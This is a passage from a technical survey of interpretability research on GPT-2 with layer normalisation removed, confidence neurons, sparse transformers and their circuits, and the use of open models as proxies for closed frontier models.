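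Removing layer normalisation does not make attributions in the original model any more accurate. Researchers can compute exact direct effects there with the subtraction that the team used as its reference, but those effects may not sum to the total. In the example, A's direct effect on its own pattern is 0.6 and B's is −0.4, which add up to 0.2, although the pattern's actual size is 0.6. Removal fixes the scale, so the contributions always sum to the total, which makes it much easier to divide a model into circuits.

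Attribution patching did not improve. It is a shortcut for activation patching, the swapping of states between prompts that researchers used on looped models. Each swap of an activation a from a "clean" prompt into a "corrupted" one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the resulting changes in the output f at once from a gradient:

change ≈ ∇f(corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

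The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. Normalisation violates this assumption because it cancels any change in a vector's length. Many researchers suspected it was the main source of error. The team tested 480 indirect-object prompts (such as "John gave the drink to"), patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalisation changed the accuracy score by −0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so accuracy did not improve. The softmax in attention and the MLPs are also nonlinear and presumably cause most of the error.

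### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in GPT-2 affect the output through layer normalisation's division. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a few neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but hardly affect any particular token's logit. These neurons, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, write almost entirely in directions that the output layer ignores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

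Suppose the output layer ignores component B's pattern, and that without B the top token's logit is 2 higher than its only rival's, which gives it a probability of 88%. When B writes, σ rises from 3 to 5, which shrinks the gap to 1.2 and lowers the probability to 77%. B makes the model less confident without changing which token comes first.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting σ change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the loss. For six confidence neurons, holding σ fixed removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution would miss the part that depends on σ. They found confidence neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. When a text repeats itself, these neurons lower the model's confidence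 that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

These neurons have no way to act when the scale is fixed. Baroni and colleagues nevertheless found that the same three neurons top the list in GPT-2 Medium before fine-tuning, in the control and after removal, although a reader commenting on Heimersheim's forum post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, expected them to disappear. Their output weights are still large, and they still write in the directions that the output layer ignores. But replacing all three with their averages lowers the entropy of the original model's predictions by over 3%, and has no measurable effect in the model without normalisation. A researcher who identified confidence neurons from the weights alone would therefore wrongly conclude that the model without normalisation has them.

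These neurons are a rare example of structure that remains in a model after losing its function. They probably persist because fine-tuning was short and the prediction loss has almost no gradient with respect to them once they stop affecting the output.

### Does anything replace them?

Baroni and colleagues do not identify anything that replaces layer normalisation. The models without it are overconfident, which suggests that at least part of its function is lost. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of predictions fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53, and the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034.

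The missing neurons explain only part of the difference. When the team disabled the top three in the Small control, its entropy fell to match that of the model without normalisation, but a loss difference of about 0.06 remained, which is nearly the whole loss gap between the two models. The slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

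Fine-tuning also causes part of the change. In the controls, the confidence neurons still worked but had less effect than in the originals. The team writes in an online summary, also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, that it has no good explanation for this and that the neurons matter much less in the largest models. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy after removal (2.381) was between the control's (2.358) and the original's (2.396), so the usual description of these models as overconfident hardly fits the largest one.

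Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) suggest another possible cause in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. Once the correct token has the highest logit, multiplying every logit by a number above 1 lowers the loss. With the final normalisation in place, training can't do this by lengthening the final state. Without it, the logits can keep growing. Kanavalau and colleagues saw this growth in small models trained on children's stories, and prevented most of it with a loss that keeps the state near a fixed size. Baroni and colleagues also used an extra loss, but its target changes with each batch, so it doesn't fix the overall size.

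Their own removal method fades all the chosen normalisations out together, using a weight g that falls smoothly from 1 to 0:

output = g · (normalised state) + (1 − g) · (state with a fixed scale)

One version removes the normalisations inside the layers but keeps the final one. On filtered text, its loss was 0.015 to 0.042 lower than that of Baroni's models across all four sizes. It also avoided the extreme failures of GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered Pile. The confidence neurons should still work in this version, though Kanavalau and colleagues did not test them. But these neurons depend on the same final division that causes the error in direct logit attribution, so no choice of which normalisations to remove can give both exact attribution and working confidence neurons.

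### How alike the internals are

Baroni and colleagues suggest that people can study their models either as language models in their own right or as proxies for the original GPT-2 models. They justify the second use by the similarity of the internals, but advise caution because the similarity is not exact. Heimersheim had been more reserved, writing that nobody knew whether findings would transfer.

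The closest thing to a comparison of circuits is a by-product of the patching experiment. For the indirect-object prompts, the team mapped which layers and token positions carry the information that decides the answer. The maps look much the same in the original, the control and the model without normalisation. This is encouraging, but the maps cover the whole residual stream rather than individual heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, listed the effect of the normalisation layers among what it could not explain. Baroni and colleagues did not repeat that head-by-head analysis on their models.

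A small increase in loss does not establish that a model's mechanisms are unchanged. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) found that DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, writes fluent text without the indirect-object circuit. Distillation is a much harsher change than removing normalisation, however. DistilGPT-2 lacks the later layers that contain many of the circuit's heads, and its perplexity was 52% higher than GPT-2's, while removing normalisation raises perplexity on filtered text by only 3% to 10%.

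The other known difference is in the length of the state vector for a sequence's first token. In GPT-2 Medium with normalisation, an early attention layer raises it from about 500 to 3,600, far above any other token's. After removal, it stays between 300 and 500. This makes sense because normalisation would shrink the long vector before it reached the next layer, while a fixed scale would leave it several times too large. The extra loss also discourages such outliers, but the same change appeared in runs without it.

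Many heads direct much of their attention to the first token, and earlier researchers had linked this to the unusual length of that token's vector. In the fine-tuned model, the vector no longer has this unusual length, yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. Either the length mattered less than researchers thought, or the fine-tuned model produces the pattern in some other way, and a researcher could not tell which from attention maps alone.

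### Using the models as proxies

Because the two versions share a starting point, a researcher can fairly safely look for a circuit in the version without normalisation, where contributions add up, and then ablate the same heads in the original. If the circuit is an artefact of the change, the ablation should reveal this. The check can expose a mechanism that the original lacks, but not one that the version without normalisation has lost. Researchers who studied only the models without normalisation would have had no reason to test the confidence neurons in the original.

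In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started with a model the size of GPT-2 Small that already had simpler attention and MLP functions. Removing its normalisation raised the loss by 0.0087. He then replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs and proved that a circuit using one of these programs chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts. The paper states that the proof covers the modified model and does not show that the original heads carry out the program.

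Somani also checked whether his changes had created a backup for those two heads. With both switched off, the model without normalisation still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right, both before and after he installed the programs. He then froze every weight outside the two heads during the last stage of training, so that training could not build a new route around them. The backup therefore predates the programs. However, Somani does not report the same test on the model before he removed its normalisation, so the removal may have helped to create the backup.

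## Transformers trained to be sparse, and what they share with dense ones

Baroni and colleagues started from trained GPT-2 models, so they could compare each part with the original. Other researchers train new transformers in which few neurons are active at once, or few weights are nonzero. Each part then has fewer functions and connections, which should make it easier to understand. But a sparse transformer trained from scratch has no original to compare it with. Using it to learn about ordinary dense models, in which almost all weights are nonzero, requires evidence that both kinds learn similar mechanisms.

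### Softmax linear units

Many neurons in a transformer's MLPs respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, and so stores features as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic by changing the activation function, which an MLP applies to its neurons. The usual function, GeLU, is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the neurons compete:

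SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, so a neuron that is active alone keeps its strength. An input of (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a pattern spread across many neurons shrinks.

Models with the SoLU activation function alone predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after the function closed this gap. The team trained pairs of SoLU and ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

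Evaluators then spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the softmax accounts for only part of the gain.

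The normalisation also weakens the case that SoLU removes superposition. It cancels the softmax's denominator:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). After normalisation, both are (1, 1, −1, −1). Someone who inspects the neurons before normalisation, as the evaluators did, could dismiss the first pattern as negligible even though it reaches the next layer at full strength. Elhage and colleagues worried that features spread across neurons were being "smuggled through" like this and would be harder to see than in an ordinary model. They examined one neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text, although this check was informal and not blinded.

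They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations provide little evidence of what it does when weakly active. SoLU encourages the kind of clean, strong activation that the evaluators looked at. The paper says the two kinds of network perform "equivalent computations", but matching losses show only that the networks predict equally well.

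A hard cutoff stops information from passing through weak activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories. In the main model, each MLP keeps its 8 most active neurons out of 8,192 and sets the others to zero. A language model described each of 100 neurons and used the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate them. Its predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached 67%, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than the extra neurons.

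### Almost all weights zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the connections sparse as well. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't use a concept that is spread across hundreds of places, so there is pressure during training to keep each concept in one place.

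Training began with a dense network. After every step, the training code kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping gradually fewer over the first half of training. The team also allowed only about 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero in most places in the network, and added a dense table of which token tends to follow which so that the sparse weights didn't have to store this information.

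The models were trained on Python code. The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node in the circuit is one neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one read from or write to a channel (a single entry) of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The pruning method learns which nodes to keep and fixes every other node at its average value over the training text. The target loss on each task is 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

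Gao and colleagues found that, at any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Counting edges favours the sparse model. A dense model has 100 edges between ten neurons and the ten channels they read from, while a sparse model may have only a few. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories and counted nodes instead. All three sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third task, only two of them did, and the reduction was smaller.

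Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the nodes in a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, at least when judged by mean ablation.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening quote. The first is positive for either kind of quote, and the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the second number. The model then closes the string with a double quote if that number is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

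The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the nine edges don't explain everything the components do. The team did use ordinary code to test the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or, if it is nested inside another list, with "]]". It works in three steps:

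1. The embedding of an open bracket activates a few "bracket detector" channels.
2. An attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens, so it writes the average of the detectors.
3. A second head uses that average as its query. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that absorbs its attention unless another score is higher. The head therefore promotes "]]" only when the average is high enough.

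The first head's signal is proportional to B/n, where B is the number of open brackets and n is the number of tokens so far. If the threshold is 0.15, then ten tokens into the text a flat list gives a signal of 0.1 and a nested list gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly.

This account predicts two mistakes. A stray open bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the list's signal to 0.2, so the model should wrongly close it with "]]". A nested list with 40 tokens has a signal of only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with "]". Gao and colleagues produced both mistakes, and confirmed that long lists cause the mistake in the whole network as well as in the pruned circuit. These results are much better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the team derived the mistakes from the mechanism before looking for them.

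The published diagram is slightly simpler than the network. In the network, the next attention layer repeats the averaging step and amplifies the signal. The team removed this layer from the circuit and rescaled the first head's output to compensate. So even a very sparse model can contain redundant components. Kerce regarded such redundancy as a product of ordinary training.

### Failures that dense models share

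Dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack isn't specific to sparse models.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared algorithm than shared successes, because nearly any sensible algorithm closes a short list correctly. The list's length would not affect an algorithm that counted brackets exactly, so the dense models' failure on long lists is evidence against exact counting and is consistent with averaging.

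Other algorithms would also fail on long lists, though. Suppose a dense model has a head that searches for the outer bracket, giving it a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. The softmax then gives the bracket this share of the head's attention:

e³ / (e³ + n − 1)

That is 69% with 10 tokens but 9% with 200. This head would also lose track of nesting in a long list, even though it doesn't average anything. Or the dense models may have seen few long nested lists in training.

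Adding stray open brackets before a long nested list could show whether a dense model averages or has a head that searches for the outer bracket. If the model averages, the extra brackets should raise B/n and restore the correct "]]", but they would not help a head that searches. Researchers could then look for the depth signal inside the dense model and change it directly to see whether the answer changes.

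The other similarity that Gao and colleagues report is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms. The tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are mostly hard for dense ones too, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained with different seeds. But much of a token's difficulty comes from the text. Almost any model of Python will predict the colon after "else" easily and a newly invented variable name poorly.

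### Do circuit patterns recur?

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers learn universal circuit motifs, patterns that recur in sparse and dense models of all sizes. If so, researchers could identify these patterns in small sparse models and then look for them in large dense ones.

Another of their circuits supports this idea. In code that begins with "current = set()", the model later has to retrieve the fact that "current" is a set. An attention head copies the variable's name to the position of "set()". When the name appears again, a later head uses it as a query to find the position with the matching name, and copies the type from there. Induction heads in ordinary transformers work similarly. One head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head searches for a matching mark.

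The resemblance is encouraging, but copying what followed an earlier occurrence is useful in almost any text, and two attention layers are a natural way to do it. More specialised patterns may vary more between models. On indirect-object identification, Sun and Toneva found little similarity between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, both of which are dense. A pattern found in a sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about a given dense model until someone tests it there.

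### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

A more direct approach is to train a sparse model to match a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues do this with bridges, which are small encoder-decoder pairs placed before every attention block and MLP. At point i, the encoder f_i converts the dense model's state d_i into a sparse-model state, and the decoder g_i converts the sparse model's state s_i into a dense-model state. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest entries of the output, while the decoder is linear. The dense model is already trained, and Gao and colleagues train the sparse model and the bridges together.

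Training adds three losses to the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss:

L_match = Σ [NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i)]

L_dense→sparse = Σ KL(y, S_i(f_i(d_i)))

L_sparse→dense = Σ KL(y, D_i(g_i(s_i)))

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size, and y is the dense model's prediction. S_i and D_i are the layers after point i in the sparse and dense models. The first loss penalizes inaccurate translation. The other two apply to hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalize differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

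The team tested whether a change to one interpretable channel in the sparse model would carry over to the dense one. They took the difference between the channel's values on two contrasting prompts, converted it through the bridge, and added a fraction of it, from 0 to 1, to the dense model's activations.

- In the first test, the sparse model had a channel for the type of quote. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the team pushed the channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.
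- The second test used a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and the team pushed the channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

### Does a bridge find a correspondence or create one?

Bridge training leaves the dense model's weights unchanged, as training a tuned lens does. The bridge losses do shape the sparse model's weights, favoring states that translate well between the two models. Any resemblance between the models is therefore partly a product of this training, but it comes from changing the sparse model to suit the dense one, which a researcher who wants to understand the dense model would prefer.

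The remaining risk is in the translation. The third loss trains the decoder to produce states from which the dense model predicts correctly, but such a state might work by pushing the dense model in a direction it rarely uses on its own. Steering would then change the answer without revealing how the dense model normally represents quotes. To check, one could compare the translated change with the actual difference in the dense model's states between single- and double-quoted prompts. Adding that difference directly would also be a useful baseline. If it steers the dense model equally well, the steering tests give little evidence that the sparse circuit is needed to explain the dense model.

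Bridges also connect the models only between blocks. Two attention blocks can produce matching outputs with different heads, so a good bridge could show that two models pass through the same sequence of states, but not that they compute each step in the same way. The hybrid runs test even the sequence only partially, because each run switches models once. If each of L layers can be sparse or dense, there are 2^L possible mixtures. A stricter test would include runs that switch back and forth.

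The bridged sparse model's circuit for closing strings resembles the one in a sparse model trained without bridges. This is some evidence that the bridged model's circuit really corresponds to the dense model's, because the bridge losses would probably have pushed the sparse model towards a different circuit if the dense model closed strings in a very different way. However, the comparison is only qualitative, and sparsity may have led both sparse models to the same simple solution.

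Korznikov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one with 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. A dense neuron's weights resembled the weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This shows that a dense layer can hold a sparse computation in superposition, but not that ordinary dense models contain such computations, because this layer was trained to imitate a sparse one.

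### Circuits that pruning can invent

All these comparisons assume that the sparse model itself uses the circuit that pruning finds. Drori gives good reasons to check.

Pruning switches off thousands of nodes, which changes a network so much that the search for a circuit can assemble a new mechanism from what is left. The clearest evidence comes from a nonsense task. Drori set the correct next word as "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. Choosing the correct pronoun, a real task, needed about 10 nodes.

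Circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they were pruned from. In one model, an attention head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the values the head copied were close to zero everywhere except at the name. Another node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned circuit.

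Drori then pruned one model 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", each with one male and one female name. A circuit can predict the pronoun correctly by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that used only the second rule, which fails whenever both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on that rule.

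Normalisation contributes to the problem. Pruning shrinks the final state, and the last normalisation scales it back up, so a few nodes can have a large effect on the logits. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scale improved the results on same-gender names for one model but worsened them for another.

Drori set the pruned nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which Drori suggests may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests, such as replacing each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on a random input. The bracket circuit is less open to Drori's objection than most, because it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made.

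Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. One commenter on the post proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. A circuit that works only because the ablated nodes happen to cancel out would fail this test.

### Comparing the circuits directly

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for the same circuits in dense and sparse 416-million-parameter transformers trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. In the sparse model, 75% of the weights were zero. Sheng and Fu grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, and took the ten most important groups from each model. The overlap, measured as shared groups divided by all distinct groups, was 0.16, about what random selection would give.

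The overlap between the two models' ten most important attention heads was 0.03 with random tie-breaking. Many heads had tied scores, and breaking ties by head number in both models raised the overlap to 0.67. Neither figure is much evidence about mechanism, because the comparison matches heads by number.

Sheng and Fu also describe paired examples in which the two models perform the same steps with different components. In both, a head selects an earlier position and copies information from it, and later MLPs raise the score of the right answer. This fits the view that the models share broad patterns but differ in details, though these steps are general enough to fit many other transformer computations.

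A comparison is more informative when the sparse model starts from the dense one's weights. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo further so that each token reads from very few others. For each pair of positions i and j, a gate that is either 0 or 1 decides whether any information passes:

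minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

The loss limit τ was close to the original models' losses, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo. Only 0.22% of GPT-2's attention connections and 0.44% of OLMo's stayed open. Circuits for particular tasks used up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 still used heads with the familiar induction pattern.

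The smaller circuits could be the original ones without their redundant connections, or they could use different heads to perform the same task. Because the sparse GPT-2 started from the original's weights, researchers could check which heads and edges the two circuits share. They would also need a copy of GPT-2 trained for just as long without the gates, to see how much of any difference comes from sparsity.

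Single weights also differ between sparse and dense transformers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable if its rule reliably passed on new text.

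| Model | Nonzero weights that are robustly interpretable |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's pair is a matched comparison, so sparsity seems to make individual weights easier to interpret. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no such rule. The dense model could also be doing the same computation spread over many weights, each with a small effect, so the gap doesn't show that it computes something else.

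A dense model's circuits may also look larger than they are because of how researchers search for them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons in ordinary language models describe a computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. If researchers can find compact circuits in dense models without retraining them, some of the 16-fold difference may come from the pruning method used to measure it.

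### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that can handle scattered weights. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which wastes more computation.

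Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to fully interpret frontier models this way or to train sparse ones from scratch. In an online comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to pretrain a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. Larger sparse models offer a better balance of capability and circuit size, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

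For now, the released sparse models are small enough to study in detail. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), for example, uses one of them to map which neurons respond to particular concepts in Python. One of two ways Gao and colleagues propose to go further is to build a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3 and catalogue their circuit patterns. The catalogue would be useful to the extent that the patterns recur in dense models. This approach also depends on the benefits of sparsity lasting as models grow, and SoLU's much smaller gain at 64 layers suggests they may not.

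The other is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model and would not require the same patterns to appear in every transformer. It would still depend on whether bridges capture how the dense model produces behaviours much more complicated than closing a quotation mark.

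## Using a transparent or open model to study a closed frontier model

A sparse model with bridges is an example of a proxy, a model that researchers study in place of another. Academics, auditors and other outsiders need proxies because they can't look inside most frontier models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access through an API (an interface that takes prompts and returns outputs). The developers have the weights but also need proxies, because their models are too complex for anyone to read in full.

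A developer who finds a mechanism in a proxy can check whether the target has it too by searching for it there and ablating it. An outsider can only change the target's prompt and observe its output.

### Comparing models from the outside

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eleven ordinary language models can stand in for one another. Four were Llama models, four Qwen, two GPT and one Gemini. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage.

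Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. That is enough to compute the log-odds of the answer:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

Positive log-odds ℓ mean that the model favours "true" over "false". The log-odds also let an outsider measure the closed model's final state z along one direction. A token's logit is the dot product of z and that token's vector u in the output layer. The softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, and this constant cancels in the difference between the two log-probabilities, so ℓ = z · (u_true − u_false).

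To find out which parts of a prompt matter, the team used leave-one-out attribution. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far ℓ fell. Suppose a passage has two sentences, and two models both give "true" a probability of 80% and "false" 20%:

| Probability of "true" | Whole passage | Without sentence 1 | Without sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 50% |

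Those probabilities correspond to log-odds of 1.39 for 80%, 1.10 for 75% and 0 for 50%. Sentence 1 therefore has an attribution of 1.39 in model A and 0.29 in model B, and sentence 2 has the reverse. The models give the same answer with the same confidence but rely mainly on different sentences.

The team measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. Across all 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for log-odds and 0.45 for attributions. For pairs of an open model and an API-only model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.17.

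The moderate agreement on sentences reflects more than their position and role. When the team shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same position and role, in prompts where the models had given the same answers, r² for sentences in the passage fell from 0.40 to 0.02. Random variation between runs can't explain the disagreement, since it would still allow an r² of at least 0.91.

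Of the six models that the team reached through an API, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed, and all three are well behind the current frontier. The other three are large Llamas, whose weights are public. The team left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they return no log-probabilities.

### Why agreement on answers looks higher

The figures 0.72 and 0.45 give only qualified support to the conclusion that models agree more on the answer than on the reasons for it. The revised paper notes that the 0.72 depends heavily on mixing true and false questions.

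Suppose two models have log-odds of about 5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, with variation of about 1 around each value that is unrelated between the models. The r² between their log-odds is about 0.92 over all questions, because both models separate true from false, but zero within the true questions alone. Attributions are differences between log-odds for the same question, so a constant gap between true and false questions cancels out.

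Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each type of question:

| Questions | r² for log-odds | r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap mostly disappears within one type of question, and it reverses when both models are right. Selection partly explains the reversal, because keeping only correct answers of one type leaves a narrow range of log-odds, and correlations usually shrink when the range does. So neither number should be used to judge the other. The result that matters for proxies is the attribution score itself, which stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 however the questions are divided.

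Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing a proxy, because pairs of models that agreed more on answers also agreed more on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Attention patterns are a poor guide

With open models, the team could also compare internal measurements. Attention averaged over all heads and layers was very similar across models (median r² of 0.90), but one model's attention to a sentence explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions (r² of 0.002).

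This is partly because attention has no sign. A model may attend strongly both to a sentence that supports "true" and to one that supports "false", but the attributions of those sentences have opposite signs. When the team ignored the signs, attention accounted for about 0.20 of the variation in the size of the attributions, and for 0.14 within the passage. A better predictor was how far the proxy's final state moved when the team deleted a sentence. Within the passage, that distance accounted for 0.43 of the variation in the size of another model's attributions.

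These results show that two models can attend to the same positions but use the information from them differently, which is another reason not to match heads by attention pattern alone. Averaging over every head could hide differences between individual heads, though, so a single head's attention pattern may still be informative.

### When an open model explains a closed one

Proxies do well on a group of questions, but the averages don't show this. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported the proxy's answer, which requires no access to the target. They then checked how often the most influential sentence in the passage was the same for the target as for the proxy, Qwen 2.5 14B.

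| Target | Top third of questions | Other questions | Word-overlap guess, top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% | 46% | 63% |

Guessing at random would match 29% of the time on the top third. The last column comes from choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question, so some of the agreement requires no language model. Qwen still did about as well as a second API model would have, since pairs of API models agreed with each other on 78% of the same questions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as good a proxy as Qwen. Selecting questions where the proxy was more confident in its answer didn't increase the match rate for any target.

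This is the best direct evidence that an open model can explain a closed one, but it has two important limits. The proxy answered "true" to more than 80% of the questions in the top third. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and deleting parts of the passage cannot reveal that.

The other limit is that Qwen matched the targets less often on mistakes it didn't share. When a target and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they shared a top sentence on 66–80% of the top third. When the target was wrong but Qwen was right, the figure was 40–49%. A proxy can help explain errors that it also makes, but an auditor will often be interested in an error that only the target makes.

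Proxies are even less reliable when the instructions change. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, replacing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) raised average agreement on answers from 0.39 to 0.48, but the resulting changes in log-odds had an r² of only 0.09 between models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer and agreed closely on answers, at 0.84, but the r² for their changes was only about 0.10. A developer who uses last year's model as a proxy for this year's can't assume that the two respond alike to new instructions.

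### From inputs to mechanisms

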